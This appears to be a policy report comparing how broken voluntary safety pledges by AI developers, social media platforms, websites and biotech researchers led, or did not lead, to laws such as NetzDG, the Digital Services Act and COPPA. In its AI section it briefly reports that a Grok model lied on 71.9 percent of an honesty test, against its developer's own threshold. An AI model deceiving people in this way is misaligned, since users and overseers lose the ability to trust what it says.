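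These lapses prompted at least one call for legislation. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, told Nolan and Kahn that if developers kept falling short, lawmakers would have to write transparency requirements "that the companies can't shirk". His argument closely matches the learning hypothesis, but he was an adviser on AI governance, not an official who had changed position.

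### A vague pledge beside a dated one

Inflection, a small American developer, signed both the White House and the Seoul commitments, so it can illustrate the difference wording makes. In the seventh White House commitment, "companies commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", the staff who deal with abuse of a product. Wang and colleagues had to decide what that meant. They gave the point to companies that identified such a team and showed that it had adequate resources or authority. Only Google and Inflection earned the point.

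If Inflection then halved the team, it could say that the remaining staff had more authority than before, or that software now did much of the work, and outsiders would not know enough about the team's budget or powers to disagree. Inflection could also use the word "generally" to excuse most exceptions. Nobody can show that the fourteen companies that did not earn the point broke the promise either, because there is no agreed definition of failing to empower a team.

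The Seoul commitment, in the text that AGORA preserves, was to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks by the upcoming AI Summit in France". Ten months after the summit, METR's list still had no framework from Inflection. Anyone can repeat that check, and Inflection could refute the finding by producing the document. The company might have a good excuse, for instance that it no longer builds frontier models, but it still missed the deadline.

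Even with a deadline, people can still argue about whether Samsung's document, which covers AI that runs on devices, counts as a framework focused on severe risks, or whether xAI's February draft did. Gallagher writes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from The Midas Project, that xAI's draft consisted largely of placeholders.

People can also dispute whether a company broke a pledge that sets a numerical limit. According to Gallagher, xAI's framework of August 2025 ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 percent of the time on the test. The company replied that the limit did not apply because the model was designed for coding.

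Google's framework has a vaguer trigger, requiring new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 Google updated its Deep Think reasoning mode, which then scored 84.6 percent on an abstract reasoning test. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Google told The Midas Project that its evaluations of the older model covered the update, and later said it had also run more safety evaluations. Readers can assess xAI's answer using two published numbers, but Google's depends on tests that outsiders have not seen.

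### Trackers in 2026

The Midas Project records such cases in a running log called Watchtower. One of its 2026 entries concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model the company rated "High" for cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project argues that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developers' intentions. It has also alleged a breach of California's S.B. 53, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear. No independent body could settle the dispute before OpenAI released the model.

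The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) is broader in scope. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence gathered up to 3 June. The table shows each company's grade beside its record on the Seoul deadline.

| Company | Signed the Seoul commitments? | Framework published by December 2025? | Index grade, July 2026 (out of 4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
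| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Yes | No | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Yes | Yes, after a placeholder draft | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | No | No | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Yes | No | F (0.33) |

The index is more a general safety assessment than a count of broken promises. Only one of its 37 indicators concerns the Seoul commitments, and others cover topics such as privacy and military use. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute also campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the graders share its concerns. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that release their model weights publicly, because their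 customers can add the safety controls they need. This complaint may be fair for some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral failed to publish a document it had promised.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 51 percent. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development. The scores measure what companies have written down, so a company can score well even if it ignores its own framework.

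It is less certain whether anyone with power pays attention to these grades. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. Tegmark has an obvious interest in that being true, but five of the nine companies answered the latest survey, after little or no interest at first. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of an older index, which ranked technology and telecommunications companies on users' rights. The study found that the rankings gave campaigners clear and newsworthy material, though campaigners still have to persuade someone who can change the rules.

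### Whether counting breaches punishes precise promises

A simple count of broken pledges would make companies that promise less look better. xAI was criticised over a dishonesty threshold it had set itself, but a developer with no such threshold could have released the same model without breaking any promise. DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud would also look better than Mistral on the Seoul deadline, because they never signed. Companies could even avoid breaches by weakening or dropping their pledges. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as their models approached danger thresholds.

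There is some evidence that companies respond to this incentive. Gallagher reports that just before S.B. 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document that was much thinner than its voluntary policy and attached no binding safeguards to its risk levels. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic complies with the document, because doing so is easy. A precise promise can also put pressure on the people who measure compliance. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's voluntary policy, said the earlier version had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think this had led the company to make unreasonable judgments, but any company whose own tests decide whether it can sell its product would face the same pressure.

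One reply is to grade the promise as well as the company's compliance with it. Suppose one company keeps sixteen of its twenty checkable promises, while another makes only two and keeps both. The first company has four more breaches, but it has also kept fourteen more promises. The indexes already do something like this, giving DeepSeek an F and Alibaba Cloud a D- even though neither had a Seoul promise to break. Stelling and colleagues add that an explicit limit makes any later weakening visible, so a company that sets one gives outsiders useful information even when it backs down.

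Another reply is to have every company make the same promise, as the Seoul signatories did. No company is then at a disadvantage for making a more specific promise than its rivals, but companies that refuse to sign are still not counted.

These replies overcome the objection to a raw count, but they require graders to judge what a company ought to have promised, and a company with a bad grade can dismiss the graders as campaigners. Recording a missed date requires much less judgment, so a legislator who distrusts AI safety groups can still accept that Mistral published nothing. Missed dates are therefore the hardest evidence to dispute, but relying on them is also most likely to penalise companies for making specific promises.

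Gallagher would stop AI companies from writing the standards others judge them by. In American accounting, a private board of experts writes the rules for companies under the supervision of a federal regulator. Gallagher also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards and that technologists should take the lead. An expert board for AI might meet part of that objection, since it could revise its rules faster than a legislature. But companies could ignore a board with no legal backing as easily as they ignored the Seoul deadline.

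## Technology platforms: failures measured against a threatened law

When internet companies promised to police their own services, governments did more of the checking than they have for AI pledges. German ministries paid for a test of whether Facebook, YouTube and Twitter were removing illegal hate speech as promised. The European Commission reviewed a code on disinformation, and an American regulator twice surveyed websites' privacy practices. Three laws followed, but the earlier failures clearly played a large part in only two, and the second American survey led to no law.

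### Germany's 24-hour promise

Racist posts on social networks became a political issue in Germany in the summer of 2015, when the country took in large numbers of Syrian refugees. Heiko Maas, the justice minister, wrote to Facebook to complain, then set up a task force with Facebook, Google, Twitter and several civil society groups. On 15 December 2015, the task force published a five-page paper, which no company signed (Gorwa, 2024, *The Politics of Platform Regulation*). The companies had until mid-2016 to start judging complaints by German law as well as their own rules, make it easier for users to report posts, and act on complaints within 24 hours.

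Accounts of the central promise differ. In AFP's *Germany says internet giants to crack down on hate speech* (2015), Maas described a commitment to remove "illegal content promptly, that is, within 24 hours". The governing parties later described a more modest promise to review most reported posts within 24 hours and delete the illegal ones. Anyone could easily test either version by reporting an illegal post and checking a day later whether it was still there.

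The justice and family ministries hired jugendschutz.net, a publicly funded online child-safety organisation, to run the test. After a trial run to settle the method with the companies, its staff spent July and August 2016 reporting 622 posts that broke German criminal law, for instance by denying the Holocaust or displaying banned symbols. They first reported each post from an ordinary user's account. If it was still up a week later, they reported it again through the special channels that YouTube and Twitter offered to trusted organisations, and finally emailed the company directly. They repeated the test with 540 posts in early 2017. The table combines the results from *Löschung rechtswidriger Hassbeiträge bei Facebook, YouTube und Twitter* (2016) and its sequel, *Löschung rechtswidriger Hassbeiträge bei Facebook, YouTube und Twitter* (2017).

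| Company | Removed after an ordinary user's report, 2016 | The same, 2017 | Removed after all reports, 2016 | The same, 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 46% | 39% | 91% | 93% |
| YouTube | 10% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Twitter | 1% | 1% | 82% | 100% |

The companies could have defended themselves with the last two columns, because they deleted nearly everything once an official organisation insisted. Maas used the ordinary users' figures, which measured something closer to what the companies had promised. For early 2017, the Counter Extremism Project, a nonprofit, puts the share of illegal posts removed within 24 hours at 82 percent for YouTube, 31 percent for Facebook and zero for Twitter. These percentages are rough, because they are based on only about 180 criminal posts per company, which staff found by searching for keywords. But Twitter's result was far too low for sampling error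 to explain.

### From the test to the law

In September 2016 Maas called the removal rates too low and said he would decide what to do after a study finished the following March, as Fortune's *German Minister Tells Facebook to Get Serious About Hate Speech* (2016) reported. In November he said in the Associated Press' *Germany* (2016) that if the rate stayed so low, "then we'll take legislative measures". By then Volker Kauder, who led the Christian Democrats in parliament, had also demanded penalties, saying in The Local's *Germany threatens Facebook with hate speech law* (2016) that "the time for round-tables is over". Maas was a Social Democrat, so senior figures in both governing parties now favoured a law, and together the parties had a large majority.

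Maas presented a draft in March 2017, after the second test showed that Facebook had got worse and Twitter had not improved. The governing parties introduced a bill in parliament that May. The Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken* (2017) cites each company's new removal rate in its opening pages and states that there was no alternative to a law because the voluntary commitments had proved insufficient. The bill required social networks with at least two million users in Germany to delete obviously illegal content within 24 hours of a complaint and other illegal content within seven days, and to report regularly on how they handled complaints. A company could be fined up to €50 million for a deficient complaints system, but not for a single missed post. Parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act, usually called NetzDG, on 30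 June 2017.

Lawmakers seldom cite a broken pledge this clearly, but these lawmakers also had other reasons to act. In the same bill they mentioned false news in the 2016 American election campaign. Gorwa adds that the far-right Alternative for Germany had done well in state elections, that a federal election was due in September 2017, and that a Hamburg court had declined jurisdiction in a case against Facebook because its European headquarters were in Ireland. Members of parliament were also annoyed that the companies would not tell them how many German-speaking moderators they employed. There would have been some demand for a law even if the companies had kept their promise. Their failure discredited the main alternative, and lawmakers then wrote the promised 24-hour limit into the law.

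According to the resignation hypothesis, officials who endorse a pledge tend to defend it. Maas had negotiated this pledge himself, but he publicised its failure and then replaced it. This may have been easier because he had announced a monitoring scheme on the same day as the pledge, which let him present a bad result as the outcome of a trial rather than as his own mistake.

YouTube's experience gives less reason to hope that the threat of a law will make companies behave. YouTube raised its removal rate from 10 to 90 percent in about six months and was then subject to the same law as Twitter, which had done almost nothing for ordinary users. This is the shared-reputation problem that Lenox described. A government could reduce it by exempting companies that pass the test, but the German bill exempted only small networks.

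The law could also have failed in Brussels. Germany had to notify the European Commission of the draft and wait three months for comments. According to Gorwa, a formal "detailed opinion" from the Commission would have extended the wait past parliament's last session before the election, killing the bill. Commission officials seriously doubted whether the draft was compatible with European law, but the Commission did not stop it.

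In the spring of 2016, the European Commission negotiated its own voluntary code on hate speech with major internet companies, and until NetzDG it held that no new legal framework was necessary. Similar promises by the same companies therefore led to a law in Germany before they led to one in the European Union as a whole. This fits the idea that the public test and explicit threat of a law in Germany made a difference, but the country's refugee dispute and approaching election may also have contributed.

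### Whether the German law worked

Critics expected the fines to make companies delete lawful speech. An industry association predicted a "deletion orgy". Human Rights Watch said the law turned companies into "overzealous censors", in a statement carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany* (2018). The worry was reasonable, because the law punished companies for leaving illegal posts up but not for taking lawful ones down.

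The first official reports gave little sign of mass deletion. In the first half of 2018, Twitter acted on 10.8 percent of about 265,000 complaints, YouTube on 27.1 percent of about 215,000, and Facebook on 21.2 percent of 1,704, according to figures compiled by HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin. CEPS and the Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* concluded that the law had not led platforms to "take down, ask later". But a low removal rate doesn't rule out over-removal. If most complaints were baseless, a company could reject nine in ten and still delete a lot of lawful speech, and no one was auditing the decisions for wrongful deletions. The reports also left out posts that companies deleted under their own rules. Facebook's low number of complaints suggests that most of its users were reporting posts by another route, and in 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined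 the company €2 million for under-reporting complaints.

It's also uncertain whether the law reduced hate speech. In *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 540,000 tweets posted on 21 September 2022, then checked five months later which were still online. Only about 20 percent of the hateful tweets were gone across the languages they studied, and the rate for German was no higher than for languages with no comparable law. But they used Twitter's own definition of hate speech and counted tweets whether or not anyone had reported them, while NetzDG required companies to act only on complaints about content that was illegal in Germany. So the result shows that the law did not make Twitter less hateful for German speakers, but it does not show that Twitter was ignoring valid complaints.

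However, *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Jiménez-Durán and colleagues that associated NetzDG with fewer hateful posts and hate crimes. The two findings are compatible if the law made some people more careful about what they posted without making Twitter any better at removing the rest. But people interviewed for *New School Speech Regulation and Online Hate* thought the law had made little difference to how much hate they saw.

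Tonneau and colleagues suggest that enforcement may explain the poor removal rate, since Germany fined companies for faulty reports and missing procedures, not for failing to remove content. They estimate that a platform of Twitter's size could prevent 80 percent of users' exposure to hateful German tweets for about $21 million a year, less than half the maximum fine. A fine that large would have made compliance worthwhile, but companies had little reason to expect one. NetzDG scores 3 on the outcome scale because it was a legal standard with an outside authority to enforce it, although in practice it often worked more like a disclosure law, which would score 2.

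### The European disinformation code

Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the European Union's Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018, and Microsoft and TikTok joined later. Its fifteen commitments covered where advertisements appeared, who paid for political advertising, fake accounts, tools to help users judge what they read, and researchers' access to data. Each company chose which commitments to accept and reported on its own progress every year. The signatories also promised to appoint an outside organisation to review the reports.

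The platforms never did so, and the European Commission's *Assessment of the Code of Practice on Disinformation* (2020) recorded this as a breach of the code. The failure was low-stakes, much like a missed AI safety report, and the code offered no remedy because its only penalty was expulsion. The platforms had also promised to define "issue-based" advertising, which covers subjects such as migration or the climate, but only Facebook did. Researchers still found access to data "episodic and arbitrary".

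The code led the main platforms to label political advertisements and publish searchable archives of them for the 2019 European elections, both for the first time in the EU. Much of the other evidence was impossible to interpret. Facebook reported disabling 2.19 billion fake accounts in the first three months of 2019, for example, but such figures covered the whole world, so officials could not tell what effect the work had in Europe. No one had agreed beforehand on a number that would count as failure. jugendschutz.net could report that Twitter had removed 1 percent of the illegal posts, but the Commission had to write many pages about inconsistent definitions and missing indicators.

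The Commission published its assessment in September 2020 and proposed the Digital Services Act that December. The Act became law in 2022. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including disinformation, and allows fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. Officials had written that their findings should inform the Act, and a group of European media regulators had recommended a legal "backstop" for the code. This sequence suggests, but does not prove, that the code's failure led to the Act.

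The disinformation code's failure preceded the Digital Services Act but did not cause it. Ursula von der Leyen promised the Act in July 2019, when she was seeking the presidency of the Commission and three months before the companies submitted their first annual reports. Early monitoring around the 2019 elections could have influenced that promise. But in internal emails that Gorwa obtained, Commission staff wrote in the spring of 2017 that one department had already told Germany it intended to regulate the same matter as NetzDG, more than a year before the code existed. Other pressures were also building by then. *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance* describes a series of data protection scandals, including Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data, and the spread of disinformation and hate speech.

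The code's failure probably influenced the Act's contents. The largest platforms must now pay for independent audits every year, keep public archives of their advertisements, and give qualified researchers access to data. These duties closely match the code's weakest points. They might have been in the Act anyway, since audits and transparency are common regulatory tools, but the Commission had just spent a year documenting what happened without them.

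The failed pledge in Germany may also have contributed indirectly, by leading to a national law, NetzDG, that strengthened the case for a European one. In 2017, Commission staff worried that such national laws would leave companies facing different rules in each country, and avoiding this fragmentation became one of the official reasons for the Act.

The code survived, and in June 2022 thirty-four signatories agreed to a stronger version with 44 commitments and more detailed reporting. Twitter, which Elon Musk had bought in October 2022, left in May 2023. A year or two earlier it would have lost only some goodwill by leaving, but the Digital Services Act was about to apply to the largest platforms, and Twitter could not withdraw from the law. Under the Act's recitals, the Commission may consider an unexplained refusal to join a code when it decides whether a platform has broken the law.

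The disinformation code has been a formal code of conduct under the Act since July 2025. Signing is still voluntary, but large platforms that sign must now have auditors check whether they keep their commitments. The companies promised this kind of outside review in 2018 but never arranged it. This is partial codification, because the law requires the audits but the companies still choose many of their commitments.

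Enforcement has been slow. According to Tonneau and colleagues, the Commission issued its first fine under the Act in December 2025, a €120 million penalty against X (formerly Twitter) for breaching transparency duties. The breaches included an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers seeking data. Twitter had made promises on both subjects in 2018. A separate inquiry into X's handling of illegal content was still open in 2026. The Act scores 3, with an element of step 4 because regulators can, as a last resort, ask a court to suspend a service temporarily. The code's failure accounts for only part of that score.

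### American privacy: two surveys, one law

In the late 1990s, American websites collected personal details with few legal limits, and trade associations argued that their own guidelines would protect people. In March 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, surveyed more than 1,400 sites to find out. That June it told Congress that more than 85 percent of them collected personal information. In a random sample of commercial sites, only 14 percent gave any notice of how they used the information, and about 2 percent had a full privacy policy. Most of these sites had never made individual promises, so this was a general failure of self-regulation rather than a set of broken pledges.

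The results for children were worse. The FTC (1998) testified that 89 percent of 212 sites aimed at children collected personal information, and only 1 percent obtained a parent's permission first. Tech Monitor reported that 23 percent told children to ask their parents, a much weaker safeguard. The FTC asked Congress for a law on children's privacy but gave the industry more time to protect adults. Billy Tauzin, who chaired a House subcommittee on consumer protection, told companies to write new guidelines "or run the risk that Congress will do it for you", according to the Minnesota Daily's *Internet privacy rights*.

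Congress passed the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act four months after the FTC's report. It requires sites to tell parents what they collect and to get a parent's verifiable consent before collecting personal information from a child under 13, and the FTC can penalise sites that don't. This is step 3, and the Act addressed the failure directly, since almost no site had been obtaining consent. The FTC had cited the survey in September when it testified for the Senate bill. The agency had been studying children's privacy since at least 1997, but the survey measured how widespread the problem was, which made the sites' practices hard to defend.

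When the FTC surveyed websites again in 2000, 88 percent of sites in its random sample posted at least some privacy notice. But only 20 percent of those that collected personal details at least partly followed all four principles the FTC considered basic: telling people what a site collects, giving them a choice about its use, letting them see their own data, and keeping it secure. Among the most popular sites, the figure was 42 percent. This time the FTC recommended a general privacy law. Congress did not pass one, so the outcome scores 0.

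Children's privacy was unusually easy to legislate. In a 1997 poll cited by the FTC, 72 percent of parents objected to a site asking for a child's name and address, even if the site used the information only internally. Government Technology observed that the government had already been willing to act on children's privacy. Parental consent was a familiar remedy, and requiring it affected a small part of the online economy. A general privacy law would have covered almost every commercial site, including those that depended on advertising, and would have required Congress to settle harder questions, such as how much of their own data people could demand to see.

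The second survey was also easier to dispute. A company that opposed a law could point out that the share of sites with a privacy notice had risen from 14 to 88 percent in two years. A supporter of the law could reply that a notice is not much protection, and that four sites in five still failed the full test. Both were right, because the industry had improved most on the measure that was easiest to satisfy. Nobody could make a similar defence in 1998, because the adult and child figures were both terrible.

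Politics made a general law even less likely. The five commissioners split three to two over the 2000 report, which appeared in the last months of Bill Clinton's presidency. In October 2001 Timothy Muris, George W. Bush's choice to lead the FTC, announced that the agency would put more effort into enforcing existing law before asking for new legislation. By then the attacks of September 11 had also changed what Congress wanted from data collection.

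By protecting the people voters worried about most, the children's law may have left Congress with less to gain from a broader one. In the earlier illustration, the first law would have lowered M, the remaining benefit of legislation. If this guess is right, a narrow law can forestall a broader one, much as a pledge can.

### Why some measured failures led to laws

The table applies the four tests of cause and the outcome scale to each case.

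| Case | Was the failure public before work on the rule began? | Did officials cite it? | Does the rule fix what failed? | Is there a useful comparison? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2017 | Yes, by about six months | Yes, in the bill itself | Yes, it made the 24-hour limit compulsory | Partly: the EU had a similar pledge but no law yet | 3 |
| EU Digital Services Act, 2022 | No | Yes, but after the Act was planned | Partly, through audits and access to data | No | 3, mostly for other reasons |
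| US children's privacy, 1998 | Yes, though the FTC was already studying the subject | Yes, in testimony to Congress | Yes, it requires parental consent | Yes: the same survey led to no law for adults | 3 |
| US general privacy, 2000 | No rule followed | Only by the FTC | No rule followed | Yes: the children's law | 0 |

Germany and the American children's law are the strongest cases, and in both the government had set a date for judging the results. Maas had said he would decide in March 2017, and the FTC had told Congress in July 1997 to expect a report in June 1998. Such a deadline puts pressure on the government as well as the companies, because an official who has promised a verdict looks weak if the date passes without one.

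Both governments also had figures from their researchers rather than from the companies. The researchers measured what an ordinary user or parent would have experienced, and the results were simple enough to quote in a debate. The European code had a one-year review, but the companies supplied much of the data and nobody had defined failure in advance.

The last thing the two successes shared was a law that could pass. Maas had a majority, and the children's bill had few natural opponents. The FTC's experience in 2000 suggests that this matters, because the agency again had an independent survey and a clear recommendation but not enough support in Congress. The industry's performance had also improved, however, so the comparison isn't clean. Two successes are too few to show that all three conditions are necessary. Germany and the United States were also legislating against things that few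 people would defend in public, such as Nazi propaganda and the secret collection of children's addresses, and this may have mattered more than the deadlines or the tests.

AI companies' failure to publish safety frameworks is harder to get angry about. The Seoul commitments had a deadline, and METR and The Midas Project soon counted which companies had met it. But no government had promised, as Maas did, to legislate if too few did.

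## Biotechnology: breaches that mostly left self-rule in place

Genetic engineers made their first collective safety promise before their work had harmed anyone. Researchers make recombinant DNA by splicing together genetic material from different organisms, usually so that bacteria will copy it. In the early 1970s, some scientists developing the technique feared they might accidentally create a new disease, and in July 1974 a committee led by the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments. About 150 scientists met the following February at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), they agreed overwhelmingly that work should restart with safeguards, and four or five people voted against the final statement. This moratorium had no legal force, but *Do Research Moratoria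 Work?*, a history Cook-Deegan wrote for a US bioethics commission, reports no known violations.

### Guidelines backed by grants

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most American research of this kind, adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules almost immediately. In June 1976 its director, Donald Fredrickson, issued full guidelines that matched each type of experiment to a level of containment, from an ordinary laboratory to one with airlocks and protective clothing. The NIH had to certify a vector, the DNA that carries a gene into a bacterium, before researchers could use it.

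*The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) explains that the original guidelines bound only researchers whom the NIH supported. Other federal agencies later imposed them on the scientists they funded. Companies could ignore them, although most chose to comply. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* instead says that federal agencies compelled private laboratories to obey. That is hard to reconcile with a bill described in Zimmerman's *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a congressional staff memo from early 1978. The bill's whole purpose was to extend the rules to private work and make them enforceable there.

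The same document was therefore a condition of funding for university scientists and a voluntary commitment for companies. A funding condition is hard to place on the outcome scale because a government agency can enforce it, but only against people who want the agency's money. This report counts it as external regulation for those people, even though scientists wrote most of the rules and the NIH policed research that it also funded. The biochemist Erwin Chargaff considered this an irreconcilable conflict of interest.

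### The uncertified vector

In January 1977 the NIH's advisory committee provisionally approved a new vector, pBR322, but the director still had to certify it. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco telephoned the news to his laboratory, where a colleague told Axel Ullrich, a German researcher who had been in the country for six months. Ullrich apparently mistook approval for certification and used the vector to clone the gene for rat insulin, the first mammalian gene ever cloned. Peter Seeburg, another researcher at the university, cloned the gene for rat growth hormone in the same vector.

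According to Cook-Deegan, Ullrich learned at a laboratory meeting on 4 February that the vector was uncertified, and an NIH official confirmed this to one of the laboratory's directors on 1 March. Ullrich destroyed the bacteria on 19 March. He then repeated the work with a certified vector that was technically inferior and less safe, and in May the laboratory's directors announced the success without mentioning the breach. The NIH certified pBR322 in July, so any laboratory could use it by the time Nicholas Wade, a reporter for Science, revealed the breach on 30 September.

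Senators held hearings in November, but the university and the NIH both investigated and took no further action. The investigations may not have been thorough. In a later patent case over the insulin gene, a federal judge relied on facts that the investigators had not uncovered.

Scientists could have their funding interrupted over much less. Charles Thomas of Harvard, an outspoken critic of the guidelines, lost the use of his recombinant DNA grants for five months while officials investigated a missing agreement. They cleared him of breaking any safety rule. The San Francisco breach scores 0 on the outcome scale. It led to no penalty and no law, and at the end of 1978 the NIH relaxed the guidelines because the research looked safer than it had in 1976.

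### Why Congress passed nothing

In March 1977 people in Washington thought a law was inevitable and argued only about its contents. Edward Kennedy's Senate bill would have created a federal commission to license laboratories, inspect them and fine violators up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*. A committee approved the bill in July. Senator Robert Byrd had it set aside on the Senate calendar on 26 October, less than four weeks after Wade's article, so news of the breach evidently did not save it.

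The House bill of 1978 was much gentler. It would have applied the NIH's safety requirements to everyone for two years, with inspections and a civil penalty of $5,000. Fredrickson called it "the most promising solution yet proposed" for national standards. Zimmerman never mentioned the San Francisco breach when arguing for the bill. It cleared committee but did not reach the floor. A Senate bill of 1980 would only have required laboratories outside the guidelines to notify the government of their work, and Congress did not act on that either.

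One explanation is that the research had come to look less dangerous. At a conference in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977, scientists dismissed the fear that the standard laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli* could become an epidemic pathogen. Others showed that bacteria exchange genes in nature. The benefits were also becoming easier to see, partly because of the insulin gene that Ullrich had cloned.

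Scientists also lobbied hard, led by Harlyn Halvorson, a former president of the American Society for Microbiology. Sullivan, in *Legislative the Laboratories*, reported that some of those who had first raised the alarm were now campaigning against the strictest provisions. The lobbying is hard to separate from the fall in estimated risk, because the new evidence had changed these campaigners' minds.

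But some of the lobbying had little to do with danger. In February 1977 Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed an ordinance slightly stricter than the NIH guidelines, as Time's *Doomsday* reported. Universities wanted federal law to override such local rules, and environmental groups opposed this. Harvard withdrew its support for the House bill after an amendment softened the language on federal standards, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*. Zimmerman thought the 1977 bills had stalled because they contained so much administrative detail to fight over. Nearly everyone involved agreed that the NIH guidelines should be the safety standard.

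The last explanation is that the NIH could already punish most of the relevant researchers by withholding their grants. This may have made the lack of a law tolerable, but the NIH had the same power in March 1977, when people expected a law. That power also didn't cover companies without grants, a gap the House bill would have closed. The fall in estimated risk fits the timing better, and probably removed the urgency that might have got a bill passed despite the disputes over procedure and preemption. It can't be the whole explanation, because Fredrickson still wanted the interim bill after the estimates had fallen.

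The breach might have mattered more if people had heard about it sooner. Legislators did not know about it in the spring of 1977, when they were drafting a law and were most ready to act. Cook-Deegan argues that news of the breach at that time could have led to a stricter and less flexible law. The news might also have reassured people, if the scientists had reported an honest mistake and shown that they had corrected it.

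### Martin Cline's unauthorised experiment

The NIH used its financial power three years later. In July 1980 Martin Cline, a blood specialist at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), infused two patients, one in Israel and one in Italy, with cells treated with recombinant genes. He was trying to treat thalassaemia, an inherited blood disease. UCLA's committee for protecting research subjects had been considering a related proposal from Cline for more than a year, and rejected it the day after the treatment in Italy ended. Cline had told the Israeli hospital and both patients that the experiment would not involve recombinant DNA. When an NIH ethicist who had heard rumours telephoned to ask about the experiment, Cline denied it. The Los Angeles Times broke the story in October.

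This was a deliberate breach that put patients at risk, but the penalties were moderate. The Departmental Appeals Board's *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340* (1982) upheld the NIH's decision to withhold $162,283 from one grant and impose conditions on the others. For three years, Cline also had to show the investigators' report to anyone reviewing certain new proposals. The timeline in the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight and Review of Clinical Gene Transfer Protocols* (2014) overstates the penalty by describing Cline as "barred from NIH funding". Cline resigned as head of department, and Cook-Deegan thinks the damage to Cline's reputation was the main punishment. The NIH could act because its guidelines by then covered all recombinant DNA research sponsored by any institution that took its money. It would not have had this power over a company without grants.

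Starting in 1984, a working group of the NIH's advisory committee developed a national review of gene-therapy proposals. The group wrote more than a hundred questions for researchers to answer before they put genes into a patient, and the committee judged each proposal in public. By the end of 1996, the committee had considered 149 proposals. National review addressed a weakness exposed by Cline's case, in which a local committee had struggled to judge an experiment of worldwide importance proposed by a senior doctor at its own university.

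It is less clear that Cline caused the change. In June 1980, a month before the experiments, leaders of three religious groups wrote to President Jimmy Carter to ask for more oversight of genetic engineering. Their letter helped prompt a presidential commission's 1982 report, which led to the new review. LeRoy Walters, who chaired the working group, wrote in a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the committee had changed its role in response to that report and to the arrival of gene therapy. Cline's experiments probably made the case for review more urgent. The outcome scores 3, but only for institutions with NIH support.

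### A death and 652 unseen reports

By the late 1990s the NIH was giving up much of this control. In 1996 its director, Harold Varmus, proposed abolishing the advisory committee and leaving gene therapy to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which already reviewed the same trials in private. Opponents saved the committee in a smaller form, but it withdrew from routine review under pressure from researchers who wanted faster decisions, according to Brown's *Zooming Through Review*.

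In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with a rare metabolic disorder that was under control, died in a gene-therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Researchers elsewhere then sent the NIH many overdue reports. California Healthline's *Gene Therapy* gives a total of 691 serious adverse events, meaning deaths and serious illnesses among volunteers. Researchers had reported only 39 of these, fewer than 6 percent, as promptly as the rules required, and the NIH had never seen the other 652. About 4,000 patients had taken part in gene-therapy trials by February 2000, according to Steinbrook's textbook chapter on the case.

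The 652 missing reports are good evidence that researchers widely disregarded a duty to report and that nobody was checking. The breaches accumulated over seven years, according to Distillations, a magazine about the history of science. The 691 events do not show how many people gene therapy injured, because many volunteers were already very ill and many of the late reports did not give a cause of death.

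The FDA halted human research at the university's gene-therapy institute in January 2000. In 2005 the university paid the government $514,000 to settle the case, and the institute's director, James Wilson, accepted restrictions on human research for five years. The FDA and NIH both tightened their monitoring of trials. Seachrist reported in the trade publication BioWorld that some members of the NIH committee still resisted proposed new standards for reporting adverse events.

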